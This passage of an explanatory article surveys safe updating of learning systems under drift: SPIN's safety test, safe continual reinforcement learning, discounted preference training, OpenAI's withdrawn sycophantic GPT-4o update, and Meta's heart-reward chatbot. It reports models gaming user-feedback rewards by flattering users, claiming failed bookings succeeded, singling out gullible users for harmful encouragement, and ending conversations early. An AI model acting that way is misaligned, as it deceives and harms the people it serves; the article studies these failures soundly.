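$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi^{\text{new}}, k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi^{\text{safe}}, k+\delta)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

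With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance that the chosen policy does worse than the trusted one is at most 5%. Keeping the trusted policy always meets this condition, so SPIN can decline to update. This makes it a Seldonian algorithm, a type that Philip Thomas and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019. The user specifies what the algorithm must avoid and with what probability, and the algorithm returns a new solution only if that solution passes a test.

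The guarantee covers only average reward, which can rise even when a small group is worse off, and it doesn't limit how large a loss can be. It also applies to each update separately. If a company released an update every week and each had an independent 5% chance of being worse, the chance of at least one worse release in a year would be 93%. To keep that yearly chance below 5%, the company would have to set $\alpha$ at about 0.001.

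### From old logs to a release decision

SPIN repeats the following steps for each update:

1. It splits the log into two parts, one for finding a candidate policy and one for testing it.
2. Using the first part, it forecasts how a possible policy would perform in the next period, by fitting a curve to importance-weighted estimates for past conversations.
3. It measures the uncertainty of this forecast with a technique called the wild bootstrap.
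4. It searches for the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound. This policy becomes the candidate.
5. Using the second part of the log, it calculates a lower bound for the candidate's forecast and an upper bound for the trusted policy's forecast. It releases the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is higher.

Each bound in the last step has a failure rate of $\alpha/2$, which keeps the total failure rate at or below $\alpha$. The search and the test use separate data because a search through many policies will find some that look good in one log by luck, and a test on the same data would not reveal that they were lucky. But SPIN reuses its test data in later rounds. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, but using fresh data for every test would leave too little for each.

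The wild bootstrap estimates how much a forecast could vary when the log contains only one history. It computes the error between each past estimate and the fitted curve, flips the sign of each error at random, and adds the errors back to the curve to create an artificial history. Fitting a new curve to this history gives a new forecast, and many repetitions show how much the forecast could vary. Each error stays at its own point in time, so a noisy week remains noisy in every artificial history. This suits logs from several policies, because importance weights make some periods much noisier than others.

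### A better average and a worse forecast

Suppose the support chatbot gives full answers, and the company is considering a policy that gives terse ones. The table shows estimated success rates over five weeks, with a straight-line forecast for the sixth. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Policy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Average | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
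| Trusted (full) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Candidate (terse) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The candidate's average is six percentage points higher, so a test that assumes the environment is stable would favour it. But its fitted line falls by 0.05 a week, from 0.76 in week 3 to 0.76 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.61 in week 6.

The candidate's errors around its line are +0.02, −0.01, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.02. Flipping the signs of the last two changes week 4 to 0.72 and week 5 to 0.64, and the forecast becomes 0.59. The 32 possible sign combinations give forecasts between 0.58 and 0.64. The same procedure gives a range of 0.68 to 0.72 for the trusted policy. Since 0.58 is well below 0.72, SPIN keeps the trusted policy. It would also reject a candidate with a forecast of 0.73 and a lower bound of 0.71, even though that candidate would probably be better than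 the trusted policy.

During its search, SPIN uses a quick version that reads the bounds directly from the forecasts. For the final test, it also adjusts for each forecast's estimated error. Five points are far too few for a trustworthy interval in either version, because the proof covers only the limit as the log grows.

Real estimates would also be much noisier. When the old chatbot gave full answers to a random tenth of 1,000 customers, the estimate for always giving full answers had a standard error of 0.08. With five weeks of such data, the straight-line forecast has a standard error of about 0.084, more than twice that of the five-week average. A new policy's forecast would have to be about 19 percentage points above the trusted policy's to pass the test. Forecasting protects against outdated averages but needs considerably more data than averaging does.

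SPIN also requires the old policy to have given every action at least some minimum probability in every situation. A developer can arrange this when the policy chooses between two styles, but it is hardly feasible when the policy chooses among all the sentences a language model could write.

### Simulated shoppers and patients

Chandak and colleagues first tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system with one user, whose interest in each product rose and fell with the seasons. The trusted policy was close to the best one for the starting conditions, and the target failure rate was 5%. They compared SPIN with a similar method that tested candidates on their past averages, and with a version of SPIN that had no safety test. The table shows how often each method used a policy worse than the trusted one.

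| Method | No change | Slow change | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test on past averages | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts, no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN's failure rate stayed near its target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds of change. Testing on past averages failed most often when change was slow, because its estimates were steady enough to justify updates even though the averages were already out of date. Under fast change, the estimates varied so much that there was rarely enough evidence to update. A company therefore can't assume that gradual drift among its users is harmless.

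When nothing changed, SPIN's caution limited its improvement over the trusted policy to 0.62 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.85 for the method that used past averages. Under slow change, SPIN improved by 0.28 and the other method by 0.12. Each figure is an average over 1,000 combinations of settings, so it doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

The second test used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy calculated pre-meal insulin doses from the patient's blood glucose and meal size. During the test, the simulated patient's body shifted gradually back and forth between two known conditions. Both methods improved on the initial prescription by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target.

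Both simulations involved repeating cycles. This suited SPIN, which fitted its trends with Fourier curves made of repeating waves, although Chandak and colleagues limited the number of waves so that the curves could not always fit exactly. Chatbot users, however, may never return to their earlier habits.

### When change is sudden

SPIN assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. Assuming only that the environment changes slowly would be more natural, but Chandak and colleagues prove that this would give almost no protection. If the next-state probabilities change by at most $\epsilon_P$ from one conversation to the next, and the expected rewards by at most $\epsilon_R$, then

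$$|\rho(\pi,k)-\rho(\pi,k+\delta)| \le \delta\left(\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P + \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total reward lies between −100 and 100. Even with $\epsilon_P$ at only 0.001 and the rewards fixed, performance can change by up to 9.9 points per conversation. After 21 conversations, the bound on the accumulated change exceeds the full 200-point range.

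Smooth performance is a strong assumption for a language product. Suppose a candidate would have solved very close to 80% of customers' problems in each of five weeks. SPIN gives it a narrow interval and releases it. In week 6 the company launches a product, customers ask about features absent from the log, and the success rate drops to 50%. The interval could not account for this drop because its width depends on past errors, which were small.

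A viral phrase that the chatbot misunderstands could cause the same drop for a single week. After week 6, a straight line fitted to all six results forecasts a success rate of 0.60 for week 7. That is too high if the rate stays at 0.50, and too low if the phrase disappears and the rate returns to 0.80. A drift detector could detect the change but not predict which of these will happen.

Like the earlier forecasting method, SPIN assumes that a policy does not change its own users. Chandak and colleagues state this limit and the one about sudden breaks, such as physical damage to a robot.

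### Robots that forget a safety limit

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of break in simulation in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. Two running robots had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. A robot arm had to avoid knocking over a coffee mug as it learned to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. Every method learned throughout the run and received a signal when the task changed.

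Coursey and colleagues tried several ways to combine safety with memory. Their most promising method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It also uses elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parts of a neural network that mattered in earlier tasks. After each task, it estimates the importance $F_i$ of every weight $\theta_i$ to the policy's choices and saves the weight's value, $\theta_i^*$. Later training then pays a penalty for moving important weights:

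$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method resists change. In the simpler running task, this worked fairly well. Safe EWC's safety cost was 393, compared with 7,368 for ordinary reinforcement learning, while its reward was about a fifth lower. The robot arm was harder. Its cost is the tilt of the mug in degrees, added up over training.

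| Method | Tasks completed | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89% | 112,210 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| Constraint with automatic adjustment | 1% | 18,057 |

The two methods with the lowest costs hardly ever completed a task, so their low costs may partly reflect the arm having fewer chances to knock over a mug. Costs also varied greatly between the five runs of each method, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

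The most worrying result came from constrained policy optimisation, which maximises reward subject to a limit on cost. Its safety violations rose sharply when the task changed from the faucet to the button, even though the rule about the mug was the same, and rose sharply again when the button task returned later. The policy had learned to protect the mug while closing a faucet, but this did not carry over to the button task. A coding agent that had learned not to delete files with its old tools might similarly delete them with a new one, though nobody has shown this with these methods.

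Coursey and colleagues also tried giving less protection to weights that had contributed to unsafe behaviour, so that later training could overwrite them. This barely reduced violations. They conclude that future methods should preserve safety limits explicitly.

All these changes were artificial. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should keep learning, lists the lack of suitable benchmarks among the field's main barriers. It notes that existing benchmarks are standard reinforcement learning tests with changes added.

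### Limits that move with the traffic

A remembered limit may still be wrong after conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes LILAC+, a system that estimates current conditions, predicts the next ones and adjusts the limits in advance. In the paper's test, a simulated car merges onto a motorway while traffic density, traffic aggressiveness and sensor reliability change.

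LILAC+ adjusts its limits in three ways. It requires larger gaps between cars when it predicts dense or aggressive traffic. It becomes stricter if conditions will probably change faster than the car's policy can adapt. It also divides what is left of a total safety budget among the remaining steps. If 4 units are left for 100 steps, each step gets a limit of 0.04, and a high predicted risk lowers this further. When the policy proposes an action that breaks any limit, LILAC+ substitutes a safer one.

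| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits prevented 97% of the violations, and LILAC+ prevented about two-thirds of those that remained. Extra caution alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because LILAC+ kept less clearance overall than the fixed limits did. But LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, a large advantage that a real system would lack. A chatbot gets no such direct signal when novices replace experts. Tomashevskiy warns that the limits may be wrong if the detection is inaccurate or the change is unlike anything the predictor has seen.

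### The interval before recovery

A policy may eventually adapt to a change and still do harm in the meantime. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, develops the second of these adjustments into a separate method aimed at this interval. A neural network summarises recent events as a point in an abstract space, and a second network predicts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the two, $A_t$, measures how much the policy will have to adapt. The method compares it with $C$, the size of change from which the policy has recovered quickly enough in training:

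$$\rho_t = \frac{A_t}{C}, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda\max(0,\ \rho_t-1)$$

$\rho_t$ is the predicted change divided by the change the policy can handle, and is unrelated to the $\rho$ used for performance above. $\tau_t$ is the highest predicted risk allowed for an action. Suppose the usual limit $\tau_0$ is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.20. If the predicted change is 0.8 and the policy can handle 0.5, then $\rho_t$ is 1.6 and the limit falls to 0.18. The method would then block an action with a predicted risk of 0.25, which it would normally allow. It can also penalise risky actions during learning.

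The test used the same merging task, with ten runs of each version. The table shows the share of steps with a safety violation.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Blocking only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Both | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

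Using both methods together gave the lowest rate soon after a change, but the margins of error overlap with those of blocking alone, which did better on the other two metrics.

The experiment was meant to study the period just after a change in conditions, but it could not isolate that period because conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step. The first 1,000 steps after one change therefore contained about 500 others, which explains why the unprotected policy had almost the same violation rate in the early and late periods. Even in the slowest setting that Tomashevskiy tried, each early period would contain about ten further changes. He acknowledges that the measurements do not show recovery from a single change. The paper also lacks a full analysis of how well the car drove, so it is unclear how much the added safety worsened its driving.

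The idea may be easier to apply to a product launch than to traffic, because a company knows its launch date and can restrict the chatbot for the first few days without predicting anything. The company would not have this advance notice when a phrase goes viral.

### Detecting, exploring and falling back

A system can detect an unannounced change and hand control to something more reliable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) combines these steps for computer networks. A detector identifies the current environment. If the environment is new, the system explores it once and trains a separate policy for it. If the environment is familiar, the system reuses its earlier policy, which avoids catastrophic forgetting. A safety monitor runs throughout and switches to a simple default policy when a measurement crosses a limit.

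The main test simulated a program that passes web requests to servers. If a server is slow, the program can send a duplicate request to another server, but too many duplicates overload the system. The learned policy chose how long to wait before sending a duplicate. When any queue grew beyond 50 requests, the monitor stopped all duplicates until every queue had fallen below 3. Without this safeguard, delays during learning could grow without limit.

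Hamadanian and colleagues compared the full system with a single policy that kept learning, using one day of real request records from a large web company. On a slowly changing workload, the full system reduced the longest delays by 22% on average. General-purpose change detectors did badly on these irregular records, but a detector based on the number and size of requests worked well. In tests with artificial switches between workloads, the system tolerated a detector that was wrong 10% of the time. It also did well in a simulation of video streaming to changing groups of viewers, where it initially limited the learned policy to low-risk decisions.

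A chatbot could use the same design, but it would need a good fallback. Stopping duplicate requests relieves an overloaded network whatever caused the overload, but a chatbot's previous version may have as little information about a new product as the current one. Handing the customer to a person would therefore be a safer default. The monitor would also need a signal that reveals problems as quickly as queue length does, and customers who follow bad advice may not complain until days later.

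*Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (2022) proposes learning the fallbacks too, by keeping second-best driving policies found during training. It leaves switching to them after an unexpected change to future work.

### Discounting old preferences

None of the papers on these methods reports a live test on a language system. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) did apply the idea of a changing environment to a language model, but they too used only stored data. They were concerned that ordinary training gives a judgement from last year the same weight as one from yesterday.

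They adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For a prompt $x_i$, a preferred answer $a_i$ and a rejected answer $a_i'$, let

$$h_i = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'\mid x_i)}\right]$$

This number rises as the model $\pi$ shifts probability towards the preferred answer, relative to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The non-stationary version minimises

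$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(h_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $T$ is the present and $t_i$ is the time of the judgement. Here $\gamma$ discounts the past, unlike the discount factor for future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a judgement from the latest period has a weight of 1, one from 50 periods earlier has a weight of about 0.08, and 100 periods of data have the total weight of 20 undiscounted ones.

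Son and colleagues constructed the drift in their datasets, so none of them shows real users changing their minds. In the first, they took survey questions and gradually changed the preferred answers from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In the second, they labelled pairs of chatbot answers with one automatic reward model up to a chosen date and another afterwards. In the third, they changed the labels from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, either suddenly or gradually.

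The experiments measured how often a trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ranked new pairs of answers according to the latest preferences. On the survey data, discounting older preferences raised this from about 55% to over 60%. The advantage was as much as 20 percentage points when most preferences had reversed shortly before the test. When nothing had changed, discounting did no worse than ordinary training.

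These results show that discounting can help when newer labels are right and older ones are wrong. Choosing the discount is harder in practice. For the third dataset, Son and colleagues calculated it from the date of the change, which a company would not normally know. Their theoretical guarantee also requires a known limit on the total drift, and halving its error bound takes 16 times as many judgements, compared with 4 times under standard guarantees that assume no drift.

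Newer preferences may also be worse. With a discount of 0.95, the latest of 100 periods has about 5% of the total weight, instead of the 1% it would have if all periods counted equally, so trolls who flood that period with ratings have about five times as much influence. Old judgements about rare dangers also lose weight as fast as old judgements about style. A developer could exempt safety examples from the discount, but would then face Amazon's problem of deciding when to retire them.

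## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user ratings as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings, and had to withdraw it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Neither mentions an attack like the one on Tay.

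### How several rewards become one

Each update to GPT-4o combined many small changes that OpenAI had tested separately. OpenAI took a pre-trained model, trained it on examples of ideal answers, and then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. These signals measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

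OpenAI says that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it has not published the formula. The simplest possibility is a weighted average:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they plan to put their savings into a doubtful business. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (The numbers are illustrative.) If user ratings have no weight, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.60. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3 and the main signal 0.7, it still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. Once the weight on user ratings passes one third, the flattering answer wins, even though the candid answer's lead on the main signal hasn't changed.

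OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory (ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations) and incorporated fresher data. It thinks these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the example shows how that can happen. Suppose the weight on user ratings stays at 0.3, but memory helps the model tailor its flattery, raising the flattering answer's user score from 0.9 to 1.0. Its total is then 0.72, which beats the other answer's 0.71. Neither change alone would have reversed the order, so both would have passed separate tests.

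OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, and it reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, whereas its second describes an additional reward that the update introduced. Commenting on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years.

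### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

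OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company normally judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test was therefore partly circular, because a model that training has made better at earning thumbs up will score higher on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. A short test would also miss advice that pleases users at first but harms them later.

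The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model at length. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease because the users in the test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. In Google's trial with Assistant users, the expert raters preferred a cautious version that the public found less appealing. So a company can't always trust one group, but it can investigate when the groups disagree. In April, OpenAI had no test for what was bothering its staff.

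### From Thursday to Tuesday

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal measurements over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

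The recovery worked because the old model was still a good fallback. The new model had not learned anything valuable enough for users to miss, and no product launch had made the old one obsolete. The recovery was also fast because the flattery reached everyone, which led to complaints within a weekend. If the model had flattered only a few vulnerable people, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

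### Had the users changed?

In its second account, OpenAI blamed the training signals and the gaps in testing. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It didn't say that the change in use had caused the failure.

The best measurements from that period come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, which applied automated classifiers to about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. The figures for names come from OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Writing and information-seeking are topics. "Expressing" is a separate category for messages that share a view or feeling without asking for anything.

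| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 451 million (June 2024) | 2,627 million (June 2025) |
| Unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| Seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| Expressing | just under 8% (July 2024) | 13.8% (June 2025) |
| Users with typically feminine names | 37% (January 2024) | 52% (July 2025) |

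The figures based on names leave out people whose names the researchers could not classify. The share of non-work messages grew mainly because existing users changed their habits. Among the earliest users, that share closely followed the share among all users. A developer who watched only for new kinds of users would have missed most of this change.

These data support OpenAI's remark about personal advice only indirectly. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the total over the whole period, and the study gives no trend for them. Some personal advice probably falls under other headings, such as health and self-care. The sample also leaves out deleted conversations and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and the missing messages may be more private than average. But total traffic grew almost sixfold in a year. Even if the share stayed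 at 1.9%, there would have been about 50 million such messages a day by June 2025, up from fewer than 9 million a year before.

More conversations of this kind would make a flattering model more dangerous, whatever had made it flattering, and might also change the ratings it learns from. *How People Use ChatGPT* used another classifier to judge from each user's next message whether the previous answer had satisfied them. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one in self-expression (small talk, relationships and role play), but by only 2.7 to one in technical help, which fell from 12% of messages to about 5% over the year. A shift from debugging to conversation could therefore raise average satisfaction even if the model didn't improve, and give warm, agreeable answers more influence in training.

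That last step is an inference, and the same study contains some evidence against it, because "expressing" messages were less likely to get a good reaction than requests for information or advice. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once on ratings from the 2024 mix of conversations and once on ratings from the 2025 mix. OpenAI has not published such a test.

Usage has kept moving in the same direction. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily until December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share of users with typically feminine names rose further in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in June that the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia since July 2023, and that people send 50% more messages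 a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. All these figures exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so part of the apparent move away from work may be work that moved to other products.

### Manipulating two users in a hundred

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and Carroll published their experiment on training with simulated user feedback. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. They used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings in four kinds of conversation.

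| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

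In each round the model talked to the simulated users, and training made the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round used the retrained model, much as a company might retrain after each release. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the only way to find better answers was to sample the model's own replies at random. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour.

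Williams and Carroll knew that most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The background notes described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. The model singled out these vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users.

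A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why averages hide this. Suppose 2% of users are gullible. Good advice earns a thumbs up from 90% of independent users and 20% of gullible ones, while harmful encouragement earns one from 90% of gullible users. Giving everyone good advice yields an approval rate of 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 88.6%. Giving the gullible users harmful encouragement instead raises it to 90.0%, so the targeted version would win an A/B test by 1.4 percentage points.

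The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and Carroll mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, and tried four versions of the filter, with different instructions, a graded scale or the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In therapy, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

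Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were gullible. This is a problem for any company that relies on a general sycophancy test. Williams and Carroll suggest inspecting conversations from the training data, which outsiders cannot do.

The background notes made the gullible users easier to identify than they would be in practice. But the effect persisted when the notes did not call them gullible, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has many other clues about who is gullible.

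### What people gave hearts to

Meta has since tested a similar reward on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chat model to earn "love reactions", the hearts that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Hearts are rare, about one per thousand replies. Han and colleagues chose them over thumbs because hearts are clearly positive and were associated with a slightly higher chance that a new user would still be active in the second week.

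They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. To check it, they compared its scores for ten earlier chat models with the change in hearts each had produced in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. They suggest using the score to block bad releases, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But none of those ten models had been trained to win hearts, and the score may predict less well once a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

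Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users at random to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in offline helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
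|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, is probably real. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. If correlation within users made the true variance only a fifth larger than they assumed, this gain would no longer be statistically significant. The safety and helpfulness scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

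People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye too early. In one example, the aggressive version answered each of several gibberish messages with a farewell. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the aggressive version, but even the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

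More generally, the tone became bubblier. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had also given the most hearts in the training data. This kind of reward gives extra influence to people who treat the chatbot as a friend. If their share of the traffic grows, the reward model's next training set will contain more of their hearts, and the tone may become even bubblier for everyone, including people who want help with a spreadsheet.

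The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, since few people like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues kept even adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. This was much like OpenAI's arrangement, in which one signal also limited the effect of another. For future work, they propose a stricter arrangement in which hearts would count only if an answer had already reached a high helpfulness score. In the savings example, requiring at least 0.7 on the main signal would rule out the flattering answer, however heavily user ratings were weighted.

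The live test counted only hearts, so it doesn't show whether the cheerful version left anyone better off. The helpfulness figures don't show this either, because they are offline scores from a separate reward model, not from the people in the test.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' judgements, even when an A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected little to change.

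OpenAI's promise to announce updates is the easiest to check. For example, its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026 describe an update that gave GPT-5.5 Instant a more natural style and fewer overlong answers. According to the OpenAI notes, the company also clarified in its Model Spec in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears directly on sycophancy. The promise to block launches is harder to verify because the public never sees a blocked update.

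OpenAI also said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people later regret. But if a company judges satisfaction by whether people come back, a chatbot can score well by making lonely people depend on it.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI continued to use its customers' behaviour as a training signal. GPT-5, launched in August 2025, combined a fast model with a slower one that reasons before answering, and a router chose between them for each request. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the router's choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router "continuously" on three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred the responses, and measured correctness.

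GPT-5's router faces a problem close to Alexa's problem of choosing a skill. Amazon's methods would suit it, since a router with a handful of options needs little exploration and can keep usable logs. But Amazon published its limits and live results, while *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture and training methods as undisclosed. "Continuously" might mean updating the router after every message or in occasional batches, as with BlenderBot 3. OpenAI has not said how far one update could change the router's choices, or whether it checked the results for different groups of users.

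Correctness helps offset popularity, but it is much easier to measure for a sum than for marriage advice. Model switching is also an imperfect signal, because a user may switch over a wrong answer or just a slow one, and someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch.

Fortune (2025) reported that many users also blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing start. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. The Decoder also reported that some users suspected that the router was sending costly requests to cheaper models to save money. The new controls also changed the training data, because a person who picks a mode in advance leaves no record of whether the router would have chosen well.

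Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their default became the fast GPT-5.2 Instant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* says the change affected hundreds of millions of people, and that reasoning models can take minutes to answer, longer than most people want to wait. If OpenAI kept training the router for its other subscribers, the new data would come from people who pay more for ChatGPT and may be more willing to wait. A router trained on their choices could suit free users poorly if OpenAI ever restored it for them.

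## Cursor: retraining a coding agent every few hours

Cursor has published how often it updates its models, which OpenAI has not done for GPT-5's router. In 2025 Cursor was releasing a new version of its autocomplete model every couple of hours, and in March 2026 it reported updating its coding agent as often as every five hours. Both models learn from what programmers do with the code they receive, which is a more concrete signal than a thumbs up but still leaves out a lot.

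### Cursor Tab and the 25% rule

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. It may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

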